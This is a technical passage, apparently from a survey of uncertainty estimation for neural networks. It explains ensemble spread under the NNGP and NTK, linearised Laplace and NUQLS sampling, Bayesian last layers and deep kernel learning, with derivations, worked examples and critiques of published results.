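The first part is the same for every member. The second, $\gamma$, is what remains of the random start after training, and it causes all the disagreement. Before training, $f_0$ is a draw from a GP with the NNGP kernel $K$. Lee, Xiao and colleagues therefore obtain the variance across members as

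$$\mathrm{Var}[f_\infty(x)] = K(x,x) - 2\,a(x)^{\top}K(X,x) + a(x)^{\top}K(X,X)\,a(x).$$

The first term is the variance of the untrained outputs at $x$. The second is negative because a network that starts too high at the training inputs also tends to start too high at similar inputs, and training corrects both errors together. The third adds the variance of the corrections, which depend on the random starting values at the training inputs.

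The NNGP kernel describes how the starting functions vary, and the NTK, through $a(x)$, describes how training corrects them. If the two kernels were proportional, the third term would cancel half of the second and leave a GP posterior variance. The kernels are proportional in networks with no biases and an identity activation function. In general they are not, and Lee, Xiao and colleagues conclude that gradient descent does not sample from the posterior of any probabilistic model. Adding members does not remove this discrepancy, since the formula already describes an infinite ensemble.

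The earlier example of one training input and a perpendicular new input, with ReLU, $\sigma_w^2=2$ and no biases, shows how large the differences can be. The table gives the variance at the new input without observation noise, in units of the variance of an untrained network's output:

| Hidden layers | NNGP posterior | Ensemble | NTK posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.95 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 3.72 |
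| 10 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 9.90 |

The NTK posterior is so wide mainly because its prior is wide. All the layers contribute to the NTK, so with ten hidden layers its prior variance is 11 times that of the NNGP. The ensemble's variance lies between those of the NNGP and NTK posteriors, both of which are legitimate for the same architecture.

The targets $y$ do not appear in the variance formula, so in this limit the spread depends only on where the inputs lie. Random network distillation trains one network to imitate a second, frozen random network on the training inputs, and uses the remaining difference at a new input as a sign of novelty. In *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that, at infinite width, half the expected squared difference equals the ensemble variance at every input, although neither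 network receives $y$. They also show that a modified random network makes the differences match a Bayesian posterior.

The size of the spread can also depend on an arbitrary setting, such as the scale of the starting weights. Young considers linear regression with more weights than data points. If the starting weights have standard deviation $\alpha$ and the prior has standard deviation $\tau$, the ensemble variance is $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ times the posterior variance at every input. The relative sizes of the error bars are right, but halving $\alpha$ halves all of them. If the loss has a single minimum, as it does with a penalty on squared weights, all the members converge to it and the disagreement disappears, even though the data have not become more informative.

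### Adding a random function to each member

He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, modify the ensemble so that it does sample from a posterior. Ordinary training adjusts all the layers, but the starting function has only the NNGP's variance, which is the last layer's share of the NTK. For each member, their method supplies the missing part:

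1. Draw starting weights $\theta_0$ as usual.
2. Draw a second, independent set of weights and set those of the last layer to zero. Call the result $\theta^*$.
3. Define a fixed function $\delta(x) = g(x)^{\top}\theta^*$, where $g(x)$ is the gradient of the network's output at $\theta_0$.
4. Train the sum $f(x,\theta) + \delta(x)$ on the data, without changing $\delta$.

At infinite width, $\delta$ is independent of $f_0$ and has covariance $\Theta - K$, so $f_0 + \delta$ has covariance $\Theta$ at the start of training. Since $\delta$ has no trainable weights, adding it doesn't change the gradients or the NTK. Substituting $\Theta$ for $K$ in the variance formula then gives the exact posterior variance of a GP with the NTK as its kernel. To allow for observation noise, each member trains on its own noisy copy of the targets, with a penalty for moving away from its starting weights. The method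 adds little computation to an ordinary ensemble and leaves its mean prediction unchanged in the limit.

Adding the random function $\delta$ can only widen the error bars, because training leaves a remainder of $\delta$, just as it does of $f_0$, and the variances of independent remainders add. He and colleagues prove that the ordinary ensemble's variance is at least the NNGP posterior's and at most the NTK posterior's, as in the table. Whether its smaller variance makes the ordinary ensemble overconfident depends on whether the NTK is a sensible prior for the problem.

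In experiments by He and colleagues, the extra caution usually helped on unfamiliar data. They first fitted networks with two hidden layers of 512 units to 20 noisy points, in two clusters, from the curve $x\sin x$. The modified ensemble's error bars matched the exact NTK posterior, while the ordinary ensemble was overconfident away from the clusters. They then trained networks to predict flight delays in 2008, using the first 700,000 flights, and tested them on five blocks of 100,000 from progressively later in the year. The modified ensemble had a slightly worse NLL when there was little or no shift, but it deteriorated less as the shift grew. It also had a lower RMSE than the ordinary ensemble at every level of confidence.

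In the image tests, the modified ensemble made far fewer confident mistakes when the test set combined handwritten digits with pictures of letters, but it had no clear advantage when the test set combined ordinary photographs with house numbers. Any method that widens the error bars will improve the NLL of an overconfident model, so the flight results are better evidence that wider error bars help than that the particular pattern of the NTK posterior does.

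### Spread as sensitivity to capacity

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, give the spread a different meaning. They study random-feature regressors, which are like networks with one hidden layer in which only the output weights train:

$$h(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\theta_i\,\phi(\omega_i,x).$$

The hidden weights $\omega_i$ are random and stay fixed. There are more features than training points, $D > N$, so the model is overparameterised and can fit the data exactly. The output weights $\theta_i$ start at zero, and gradient descent finds the smallest weights that fit the data. As $D$ grows, the prediction approaches kernel regression with the kernel $k(x,x') = \mathbb{E}[\phi(\omega,x)\phi(\omega,x')]$. We call this infinitely wide model $h_\infty$.

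In an ensemble, each member draws its own features. The main theorem of Dern and colleagues states that the average of infinitely many members equals $h_\infty$, even if each member is only moderately wide. The variance across members is then

$$\mathrm{Var}[h(x)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(h(x)-h_\infty(x))^2\big],$$

the expected squared change in the prediction if one replaced a member with an infinitely wide model. A large spread at $x$ indicates that the prediction there is sensitive to the model's capacity. Nothing in this interpretation refers to missing data.

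The theorem as stated is slightly too strong. Its conditions allow a training point whose feature is 1 or 2 with equal probability and a test point whose feature is always 1. For a training target of 1, members with two features then predict 0.675 on average, but the infinitely wide model predicts 0.6. The equality in the theorem is exact for Gaussian features and approximate in general, and the gap shrinks as the members get wider. With 200 features, the gap in this example is about 0.0005, so the capacity interpretation still holds for wide members.

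For Gaussian features, the variance has a simple form:

$$\mathrm{Var}[h(x)] = v(x)\,\frac{\|h_\infty\|_k^2}{D-N-1}, \qquad \|h_\infty\|_k^2 = y^{\top}k(X,X)^{-1}y .$$

Here $v(x)$ is the GP posterior variance without noise, and the squared norm $\|h_\infty\|_k^2$ measures how complex the fitted function is under the kernel. The spread therefore has the same pattern across inputs as the GP variance, but on a different scale. If the targets are typical of the GP prior, the squared norm is about $N$. With six training points and 200 features, the ensemble variance is then about 6/193, or 3%, of the GP variance. With the same data and 1,000 features, it is 0.6%.

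ReLU features do not follow this pattern. The formula requires that, after their correlation is removed, a feature's value at the test input is independent of its values at the training inputs. A ReLU feature depends on only a few random weights, so a handful of its values can determine the rest. Dern and colleagues trained ReLU models with $N = 6$ and $D = 200$ on a noisy sine curve and found that the variance across members had a substantially different shape from the GP posterior variance across the input range. The two variances also differed with another activation function and with two-dimensional inputs. In a simple constructed case, two test inputs with the same GP variance have ensemble variances that differ by a factor of 16/9.

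If extra capacity and extra members have the same effect on predictions, an ensemble should have little advantage over one larger model. Dern and colleagues found that ensembles and single models with the same total number of features have about the same test error. In *No Free Lunch from Random Feature Ensembles*, Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2025) prove that dividing a fixed number of parameters among more random-feature models raises the test error if each way of dividing them uses its best ridge penalty on the squared weights.

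### How far the theory carries over to trained networks

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues had already linked spread to capacity in image classification (*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*). They compared an ensemble of four networks with one wider network that performed about equally well. Both improved most over a single small network on largely the same images. For squared error, the ensemble's error is lower than its members' average error by the variance across members, so the spread indicated where a larger network would do better.

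They also found that the networks disagreed more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. But the difference almost vanished when they compared images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain, so the disagreement added little information beyond the networks' own probabilities. Disagreement may add more in regression, where a network's variance output is unreliable away from the training data.

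Dern and colleagues also tested regression networks trained on 12,000 examples from a dataset of Californian house prices. Once the networks were wide enough to fit the training data exactly, the predictions of a large ensemble were close to those of a single large network. But the errors of two large ensembles resembled each other more than the errors of two large single networks did. This differs from their theory, in which large ensembles and large single models all approach the same function. They suspect the difference arises because large networks are less stable to train.

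The formula of Lee, Xiao and colleagues suggests another explanation. A random-feature model whose output weights start at zero has no random starting function, so its only randomness comes from having finitely many features, and this vanishes as the model widens. An ordinary network also keeps the remainder $\gamma$ of its starting function, which does not vanish at any width. Two very wide networks can therefore disagree, and averaging many of them removes the disagreement. If this explanation is right, the spread of a real ensemble reflects both sensitivity to capacity and randomness left over from the starting function, in proportions that depend on the width and the initialization.

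Some evidence suggests that the leftover part is often small in large networks. Kirsch found that disagreement between ensemble members often collapses as models grow, and proposed that a large network already acts as an ensemble of smaller ones. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), graph networks trained from different starting points made nearly the same predictions, in regression as well as classification. Their errors grew under distribution shift, but using an ensemble improved the NLL by less than 3%. On one dataset, a GP with much more epistemic uncertainty had a better NLL, so the ensemble members agreed more closely there than they should have.

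Both theories assume fixed features, but practical networks learn features from the targets, so the spread of trained networks can depend on the targets in ways that neither formula describes. The house-price experiments do not settle this, because they compared predictions and errors rather than spread. Dern and colleagues compared the spread with a GP posterior variance only for random-feature models.

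### Is a Bayesian interpretation necessary?

An ensemble's spread can be useful even if it is not a posterior variance. Deciding which cases to send to an expert requires only a quantity that tends to be larger where errors are larger. A prediction that would change with a different seed or a larger network is also doubtful, whatever the reason. The GP posterior is a questionable standard, since it too depends on a choice of kernel. Jain and Bates therefore take a frequentist view and ask how much a prediction would vary if one repeated the training.

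How much this defence achieves depends on whether the pattern of the spread is right. With Gaussian features, the spread is off by the same factor everywhere, so rescaling it on held-out data could correct it. With ReLU features, the pattern can also be wrong, which rescaling cannot fix. Dern and colleagues warn that in that case, sensitivity to capacity may be a poor guide for safety decisions or for choosing what data to collect.

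Low disagreement is weaker evidence than high disagreement because members can share an error, as the reward models did. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which evaluates networks that stand in for engineering simulations, advises against automatically treating the spread as a calibrated error interval.

### Correcting for randomness in training

From a frequentist point of view, the spread measures the wrong part of the ensemble's error. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, separate the variance due to the choice of training data from the variance due to the training procedure, such as the random start. For an ensemble of $m$ networks, with $\bar h$ the mean prediction of an infinite ensemble,

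$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{ensemble mean}) = \mathrm{Var}(\bar h) + \frac{1}{m}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{variance across members}].$$

Suppose the data contribute a variance of 2 to a network's prediction and the random initialization contributes 0.5. The mean of five networks then has a variance of 2 + 0.5/5 = 2.1. The spread of the members estimates the 0.5, most of which averaging has already removed, but not the 2.

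Huang and colleagues remove the training randomness with one extra network:

1. Train a network on the data from random starting weights.
2. Train a second network from the same starting weights and on the same inputs, but with every target set to zero, the average output of an untrained network.
3. Subtract the second network's output from the first's.

This works because the second network has $y = 0$, so it outputs only the remainder $\gamma(x)$. Subtracting its output from the first network's leaves $a(x)^{\top}y$, the mean of an infinite ensemble. The same holds if training penalizes moving away from the starting weights, because the penalty changes $a(x)$ equally in both networks.

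On synthetic data with 16 inputs and 1,024 examples, the mean squared error was 0.0032 for one network, 0.0019 for an ensemble of two, 0.0012 for an ensemble of five and 0.0007 for the corrected network. The correction takes about as much training as the ensemble of two.

To estimate the variance due to the data, Huang and colleagues apply the correction to separate batches of the data, or to the full dataset and a bootstrap sample. Either approach can use as few as four trained networks, with a t-distribution to account for the small number of repetitions. Across 16 combinations of input dimension and sample size, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true function value in 95% to 99% of trials with batches and in 97% to 100% with the bootstrap. MC dropout intervals contained it in 86% to 99%.

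These tests used conditions that favoured the theory, with a smooth function, almost no noise, a single test point in the middle of the data, and hidden layers with 32 units per training example (32,768 for the largest samples). In a narrower network that learns features, training on zeros would produce different features from training on the real targets, so the subtraction would no longer cancel the randomness exactly.

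The correction also removes disagreement between ensemble members that can warn of an unreliable prediction. Where the kernel links a new input only weakly to the training data, the corrected network outputs nearly zero whatever the training targets are, so its predictions barely change from one dataset to another and the confidence interval is narrow. The members of an ordinary ensemble would still disagree there, because each member's prediction stays close to its random initial value.

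## Kernel uncertainty for a trained network

The kernels of infinitely wide networks give exact error bars but learn no features. The gradients of a trained finite network reflect the features it has learned, so one can train a network in the usual way, compute the tangent kernel at its trained weights, and use that kernel to calculate the error bars.

### The empirical NTK posterior

Let $\hat\theta$ be the trained weights and $g(x)$ the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at $\hat\theta$. The linearised network is

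$$\tilde f(x,\theta) = f(x,\hat\theta) + g(x)^{\top}(\theta-\hat\theta).$$

It is linear in the weights but can still curve with $x$, because $g(x)$ does. Fitting it is linear regression with the gradients as features. If each weight has an independent Gaussian prior with variance $\tau^2$, these features give a GP whose kernel is $\tau^2\hat\Theta(x,x')$, where $\hat\Theta(x,x') = g(x)^{\top}g(x')$ is the empirical NTK. With noise variance $\sigma^2$, the epistemic variance at a new input is

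$$v(x) = \tau^2\Big[\hat\Theta(x,x) - \hat\Theta(x,X)\big(\hat\Theta(X,X)+\tfrac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}I\big)^{-1}\hat\Theta(X,x)\Big].$$

The formula does not require a wide network, but it uses the data twice, since the training targets shape $\hat\theta$ and therefore the kernel. Strictly speaking, a prior over functions should not depend on the targets.

This dependence also makes the kernel useful. In *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels*, Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta (2026) trained a network to use a material's chemical composition to predict the temperature at which it becomes superconducting. The network's mean error was 2.11 kelvin. Kernel regression had a mean error of 2.24 kelvin with the trained NTK and 21.7 kelvin with the NTK at the random starting weights. Predicting zero for every material would give a smaller error than the untrained kernel,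 about 17.5 kelvin, so poor tuning may explain part of the difference between the two kernels.

### The same answer in weight space

The empirical NTK posterior is the linearised Laplace approximation in another form. In weight space, the Laplace approximation puts a Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$ around $\hat\theta$, and the variance of the linearised network's output is $g(x)^{\top}\Sigma\,g(x)$. If $\Sigma$ is computed from the version of the curvature that uses only first derivatives, a standard matrix identity turns this expression into the formula for $v(x)$ above. The NTK formula inverts a matrix with a row for every training point instead of a row for every weight.

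The two-weight model $f(x) = w_1w_2x$ is small enough to check by hand. Suppose it has one training point at $x=1$ with a target of 1.1, a noise variance of 0.1 and a prior variance of 1. The weights $(1,1)$ are then a peak of the posterior, and the gradient there is $(x,x)$. At $x=3$, the kernel formula gives

$$v(3) = 18 - \frac{6^2}{2+0.1} = 0.857 .$$

In weight space, the covariance is

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{21}\begin{pmatrix}11 & -10\\ -10 & 11\end{pmatrix},$$

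and with $g(3) = (3,3)$ the variance is again $18/21 = 0.857$.

*Approximate Inference Turns Deep Networks into Gaussian Processes* (Khan, Abedi and colleagues, 2019) proved the equivalence for finite networks. Its GP uses altered targets, $g(x_i)^{\top}\hat\theta + y_i - f(x_i,\hat\theta)$, so its predictions are on a different scale from the network's. *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (Immer, Korzepa and Bauer, 2020) keeps the original targets and accounts for the difference in the prior mean. In the example, the prior mean is $-x$ and the single data point changes it to $x$, the trained network's output. The variance is the same in both versions.

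The first-derivative curvature omits a term that multiplies the training errors by the network's second derivatives. Khan and colleagues note that this term is small when the network fits the data well. Immer and colleagues observe that it is exactly zero for a linearised network. They conclude that omitting the term amounts to replacing the network with its linearisation, so the predictions should come from the linearised network too.

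### Why linearising the network helps

The two-weight model has already shown why the original Laplace approximation, which runs the real network with the sampled weights, fits badly. With the numbers above, we can also compare both versions with the exact posterior for the slope $w_1w_2$:

| Method | Mean slope | Standard deviation | Chance of a negative slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.2% |
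| Linearised Laplace | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.06% |
| Original Laplace | 0.52 | 0.77 | 17% |

Under the Gaussian, the difference between the two weights has a variance of 2. A large enough difference makes one weight negative, which reverses the sign of the real network's prediction. The linearised slope, $w_1+w_2-1$, does not depend on the difference.

Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, show that this is a general problem in the directions orthogonal to all the training gradients, where the Gaussian keeps its full prior variance. Moving in a straight line along these directions leaves the linearised network's training outputs unchanged, but the real network's outputs stay the same only along curved paths, so samples along the straight lines stop fitting the data. If this explanation is right, the problem should shrink when more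 data leave fewer such directions, and Roy and colleagues found that it did. They also propose following the curved paths in many small steps, so that samples from the real network still fit the data. Linearised Laplace corresponds to a single step.

Immer and colleagues used the same Gaussian for both kinds of prediction on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The sampled networks classified 21.7% of test images correctly and the linearised network 81.4%, compared with 80.9% for the trained network alone.

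*Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) warns that the linearisation can be poor far from the training data, where the method behaves like an elaborate linear model. The method also still covers the neighbourhood of only one solution, which *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) treats as a pragmatic compromise.

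### Costs and approximations

The table below gives the approximate main computational requirements for a network with one output, $p$ weights and $n$ training points. The Kronecker row covers one layer with $a$ inputs and $b$ outputs, and its time counts only the inversion.

| Approach | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Full covariance of the weights | $np^2 + p^3$ | $p^2$ |
| Kernel on all the data | $n^2p + n^3$ | $n^2$, plus $np$ to store the gradients |
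| Kernel on $m$ of the points | $m^2p + m^3$ | $m^2 + mp$ |
| Kronecker factors | $a^3+b^3$ | $a^2+b^2$ |
| Diagonal covariance | $np$ | $p$ |

With 10,000 examples and a million weights, the kernel matrix takes 0.8 gigabytes in double precision, compared with terabytes for the full covariance. The gradients take another 40 gigabytes in single precision unless the program recomputes them in batches.

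A diagonal covariance requires the least computation but ignores all correlations between weights. Immer and colleagues found that it gave a worse NLL than the full covariance on each of eight small classification datasets, in one case 0.62 instead of 0.43.

The curvature of a layer is an average of products between two matrices, one from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. The Kronecker approximation averages the two matrices separately and then multiplies the averages. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion entries with two million. It leaves out correlations between layers and, within a layer, any link between the size of the inputs and the size of the gradients.

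Computing the kernel on a subset of the data keeps all the correlations between weights but ignores the remaining examples, so for fixed settings it overstates the uncertainty near those examples. Even so, a GP on 3,200 CIFAR-10 images had a calibration error of 0.017, compared with 0.084 for Kronecker factors computed from the whole training set. Immer and colleagues attribute the GP's lower error to the full covariance it uses implicitly.

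Three later methods, which Wilson and colleagues review, aim to use all the data at lower cost:

- The Nyström method of Deng and colleagues replaces the kernel with a low-rank version built from a subset of points.
- The variational method of Ortega and colleagues uses inducing points, with the same loss of detail as in ordinary GP regression.
- The sampling method of Antorán and colleagues draws from the posterior by fitting the linearised network to random targets with a penalty on the weights. It needs no large matrix, but each fit may stop before convergence, and a small number of samples gives a noisy variance.

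A low-rank kernel is riskier for error bars than for predictions. In the superconductor data, three directions account for 95% of the variation in the distances that Kaplan and colleagues compute from the kernel. But thousands of examples leave almost no uncertainty in those directions, so most of what remains may lie in the smaller directions that a low-rank kernel drops. If so, the low-rank kernel will give error bars that are too narrow.

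The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* regards the versions of Laplace that use only the last layer as the most practical.

### NUQLS, step by step

Wilson and colleagues propose a simpler way to sample, called NUQLS (neural uncertainty quantification by linearised sampling). It starts from an ordinary trained network:

1. Linearise the network at its trained weights $\hat\theta$.
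2. Draw a random vector $z$ with independent Gaussian components of standard deviation $\gamma$, and start at $\hat\theta + z$.
3. Run gradient descent on the linearised network's squared error over the original training data, until it converges.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with a new $z$ each time. The experiments mostly use ten repetitions.
5. At a new input, use the mean of the ten predictions as the prediction and their variance as the uncertainty.

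This is an ensemble of linear models that share one set of learned features. A pass through the data takes slightly longer than in ordinary training, but each run starts close to a solution and needs fewer passes. The runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel. The program can compute the products it needs without storing the gradients.

Ten samples determine a variance only roughly. If the predictions are Gaussian, the relative error of the variance is about 47%.

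### Why the samples follow a Gaussian process

Let $J$ be the matrix whose rows are the training gradients $g(x_i)^{\top}$, so that $\hat\Theta(X,X) = JJ^{\top}$. Each step of gradient descent moves the weights by a combination of these rows. The part of $z$ that is orthogonal to all of them therefore never changes. That part is $(I-P)z$, where $P = J^{\top}\hat\Theta(X,X)^{-1}J$ projects onto the span of the rows. The other part of the weights moves until the linearised network fits every target. At convergence,

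$$\theta^\star = \hat\theta + J^{\top}\hat\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(y-f(X,\hat\theta)\big) + (I-P)\,z .$$

Substituting these weights into the linearised network gives

$$\tilde f(x,\theta^\star) = f(x,\hat\theta) + \hat\Theta(x,X)\,\hat\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(y-f(X,\hat\theta)\big) + g(x)^{\top}(I-P)\,z .$$

Only the last term varies between runs. It is Gaussian with mean zero, and because $I-P$ is a projection its variance is

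$$\gamma^2\,g(x)^{\top}(I-P)\,g(x) = \gamma^2\Big[\hat\Theta(x,x)-\hat\Theta(x,X)\,\hat\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\hat\Theta(X,x)\Big].$$

This is the linearised Laplace variance with $\tau=\gamma$ and no observation noise. An ordinary ensemble of wide networks does not match a posterior because its starting functions and its training follow different kernels. Here the random start adds $g(x)^{\top}z$ to the trained network's output. This term has covariance $\gamma^2\hat\Theta$, which is proportional to the training kernel, so no extra random function is needed.

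Miani's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, derives the same type of distribution from geometry. This distribution gives the weights unit variance in directions that leave the training outputs unchanged and zero variance in all others. Miani develops one algorithm to draw samples and another to compute the predictive variance directly.

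The derivation depends on several conditions:

- The training gradients must be linearly independent, which requires at least as many weights as training points. Two examples with identical inputs break this condition.
- The learning rate must be small enough, and the loss must be strictly convex in the output, as squared error is. The Gaussian formula for the mean is specific to squared error.
- Gradient descent must converge. In most of the tabular experiments, Wilson and colleagues ran it for a tenth of the original number of passes, between 10 and 150. Directions with small eigenvalues converge slowly, so some of the starting variance probably remained.

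For regression, the most important limitation of NUQLS is that it does not model noise. Wilson and colleagues present this as an advantage for networks that fit their training data exactly. But when the targets are noisy, the mean is pulled towards every one of them, even if the original network had smoothed over the noise. The variance also leaves out the effect of noise on the fitted function. In the two-weight example, NUQLS gives a slope of exactly 1.1 with zero variance, although the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.33. Stopping early may reduce both effects, but the samples then no longer come from the stated posterior.

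### Setting the overall scale

The standard deviation of the samples is proportional to $\gamma$, so one can choose $\gamma$ after the runs have finished. Wilson and colleagues run the method with a small value, 0.01, then search for the multiple of the standard deviation that gives the lowest calibration error on a validation set. The search works as long as the error has a single minimum, which is plausible. They justify it by claiming that the error is convex in $\gamma$, which cannot be true for large values because coverage never exceeds 100%.

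Linearised Laplace seems to offer this flexibility too, although Wilson and colleagues say it does not. In the formula for $v(x)$, one can rescale $\tau^2$ in the same way while holding the ratio $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ fixed.

The scaled variance is the entire predictive variance, so the scaling factor also has to account for noise. For example, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the samples have a standard deviation of 0.01 at typical validation inputs and 0.05 in a gap in the data. Multiplying the sample standard deviations by 100 gives the correct value of 1 at the validation inputs, but 5 in the gap. If the true epistemic standard deviation in the gap is 2, the correct total is 2.2, so the error bar there is more than twice as wide as it should be. This error can't be detected on the validation set, which contains no cases from the gap.

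A low calibration error on test data from the same source shows mainly that the scaling factor chosen on the validation set also suits the test set. It is little evidence that the variance is larger where the errors are larger. In the comparisons by Wilson and colleagues on UCI data, linearised Laplace also had its prior variance tuned for calibration, but over a grid of only ten values, and the deep ensembles were not rescaled. The comparison of calibration scores therefore favours NUQLS, although the NLL is somewhat more informative.

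Empirical Bayes can set the scale without validation data. Khan and colleagues used the GP's marginal likelihood to choose the prior variance, noise variance and width of small networks. The chosen values gave low test error on a synthetic problem and a wine-quality dataset. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) points out that the marginal likelihood of deep networks can only be computed approximately.

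### The methods on the noisy cubic

Wilson and colleagues compared six methods on the 20 points of the noisy cubic, using a network with one hidden layer of 50 units. They plotted each method's mean prediction with a band of three standard deviations on either side:

| Method | Behaviour of the band |
|---|---|
| Mean-field variational inference | Too narrow |
| SWAG | Too wide |
| Original Laplace | Too wide |
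| Deep ensemble of ten networks | Better, and wider further from the data |
| Linearised Laplace | Contains the true curve |
| NUQLS | Contains the true curve |

The first and third results fit the known weaknesses of mean-field inference and the original Laplace approximation. The choice of prior does not explain the difference between the two Laplace methods, because the original version gave the wider band despite having the narrower prior, with a variance of 1 instead of 10.

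Wilson and colleagues also tried the modified ensemble of He and colleagues, which samples from the posterior of the infinite-width NTK, and got quite a narrow uncertainty band. They suspect that the infinite-width kernel poorly approximates a network this small. Khan and colleagues had earlier removed the middle of another one-dimensional dataset and found that the GP form of Laplace gave more uncertainty in the gap than sampling with a diagonal covariance did.

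The cubic is weak evidence for choosing between the better methods, because it is one small dataset judged by eye, and a band of three standard deviations is a lenient test. Wilson and colleagues also picked the settings that worked best on this problem, including a $\gamma$ of 5 for NUQLS, so the plot does not test the validation procedure.

The true curve eventually leaves the bands of both linearised methods, whatever the value of $\gamma$. The curve grows as $x^3$, while the prediction of a network with one hidden layer of the kind they used grows at most linearly far from the data. The network's gradients also grow at most linearly, so the standard deviation of both methods does too.

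## Whether the last layer is enough

Linearising a whole network treats every weight as uncertain, so it requires a gradient for each weight, and there may be millions. A Bayesian last layer avoids this by treating only the output weights as uncertain. It fits a Bayesian linear regression on the activations of the trained network's final hidden layer, which it treats as fixed features.

Let $\phi(x)$ be the vector of $r$ features, usually the activations plus a constant 1 for the bias, and let $\Phi$ be the matrix with one row of features per training example. With noise variance $\sigma^2$ and prior variance $\tau^2$, the epistemic variance is

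$$v(x) = \phi(x)^{\top}\Big[\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Phi^{\top}\Phi + \frac{1}{\tau^2}I\Big]^{-1}\phi(x).$$

Building and inverting the matrix takes time proportional to $nr^2 + r^3$. For an image network with 5 million weights and 512 final features, the matrix has about 260,000 entries, compared with 25 trillion for a covariance over all the weights. A prediction needs only one pass through the network.

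The drawback is that the features are learned in training, and nothing in the loss makes them vary where there are no data. If the features at $x=0$ in the noisy cubic resemble those at the training points, the regression's uncertainty at $x=0$ will be about as low as at those points. Lorsung (2021) found in *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning* that models trained in the usual way can drastically underestimate uncertainty where data are scarce. One of the proposed remedies is to train several extra output layers on the shared features, with a penalty for extrapolating alike, then discard those layers and fit the Bayesian regression to the resulting features.

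### Deep kernel learning

Deep kernel learning also uses a network $g$ to compute features, but it passes them to an ordinary GP kernel, giving $k(g(x),g(x'))$. With a linear kernel this is a Bayesian last layer. The usual training method adjusts the network's weights to maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that the GP gives to the training targets. If $C = K+\sigma^2 I$ is the covariance of the $n$ targets $y$, then

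$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac12\,y^{\top}C^{-1}y - \tfrac12\log|C| - \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi .$$

The first term measures the fit and the second penalises complexity. This balance usually prevents overfitting when the kernel has only a few settings, but *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2021) showed that it can fail when the settings include all the weights of a network. On 200 points from a one-dimensional problem, deep kernel learning gave a jagged curve that extrapolated wildly, and it overfitted more than the same network trained on squared error. The learned kernel gave almost all pairs of inputs a correlation close to 1.

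Ober and colleagues explain this with a short proof. If the kernel has an adjustable overall scale, the fit term equals $-n/2$ at the optimum, whatever the other settings. Any difference in marginal likelihood between two trained kernels must then come from the complexity penalty, which a flexible kernel can reduce by correlating all the points.

The inventors of the method dispute this explanation. Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, point out that the best scale itself depends on how well the rest of the kernel fits. Let $\hat C$ be $C$ divided by the scale. Apart from constants, training then minimises

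$$\tfrac{n}{2}\log\Big(\tfrac1n\,y^{\top}\hat C^{-1}y\Big) + \tfrac12\log|\hat C| ,$$

and the first term still rewards a good fit. Otherwise, they argue, every ordinary GP would choose an enormous length-scale and fit nearly straight lines.

The reply is right about the formula, but the extra term does not stop a sufficiently flexible network from overfitting. Suppose the network has memorised the training set, so that its single feature equals the noisy target at each training input. With a linear kernel, $y^{\top}\hat C^{-1}y$ then stays below 1, while $\log|\hat C|$ falls without limit as the noise variance shrinks. The marginal likelihood therefore favours memorising the noise. In practice the outcome depends on how one trains the model. Ober and colleagues found that small batches reduce the overfitting and that a fully Bayesian treatment of the network can avoid it. Wilson, Hu and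 colleagues agree that training needs care and list alternatives such as pretraining the network and then freezing it.

### Feature collapse

A network suffers from feature collapse when it gives unlike inputs nearly the same features. Any error bar computed from the features alone is then nearly the same for both inputs, so a strange input can get the narrow error bar of a familiar one. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) proposes to constrain distances between features from both sides:

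$$L_1\|x-x'\| \le \|g(x)-g(x')\| \le L_2\|x-x'\| .$$

The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper limit keeps the features smooth enough to generalise.

Spectral-normalised GPs, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, also preserve distances. The output layer is an approximate GP built from random features. Each hidden layer adds a correction to its input, and training rescales the weights to keep the correction's slope below some $c<1$. One layer therefore multiplies any distance by a factor between $1-c$ and $1+c$. This guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With $c=0.5$, ten layers can shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its size or stretch it 58-fold.

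A lower limit on distances also restricts feature learning, because the network can never entirely ignore an irrelevant input. Ignoring a difference between two inputs is safe only if the difference has no effect on the target, which the training data may not show. Data from related tasks can help. Zakirov and Tkačik (2025), in *Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes*, trained one feature extractor on 490 simulated tasks, froze it and applied it to recordings from 86 neurons in a mouse retina. They report well-calibrated uncertainty without the usual collapse.

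Variational Bayesian last layers (Harrison et al., 2024) use variational inference to fit a Gaussian over the output weights, usually while the rest of the network trains, so the features can adapt to the Bayesian layer. The earlier weights are still point estimates, and a prediction still takes a single forward pass.

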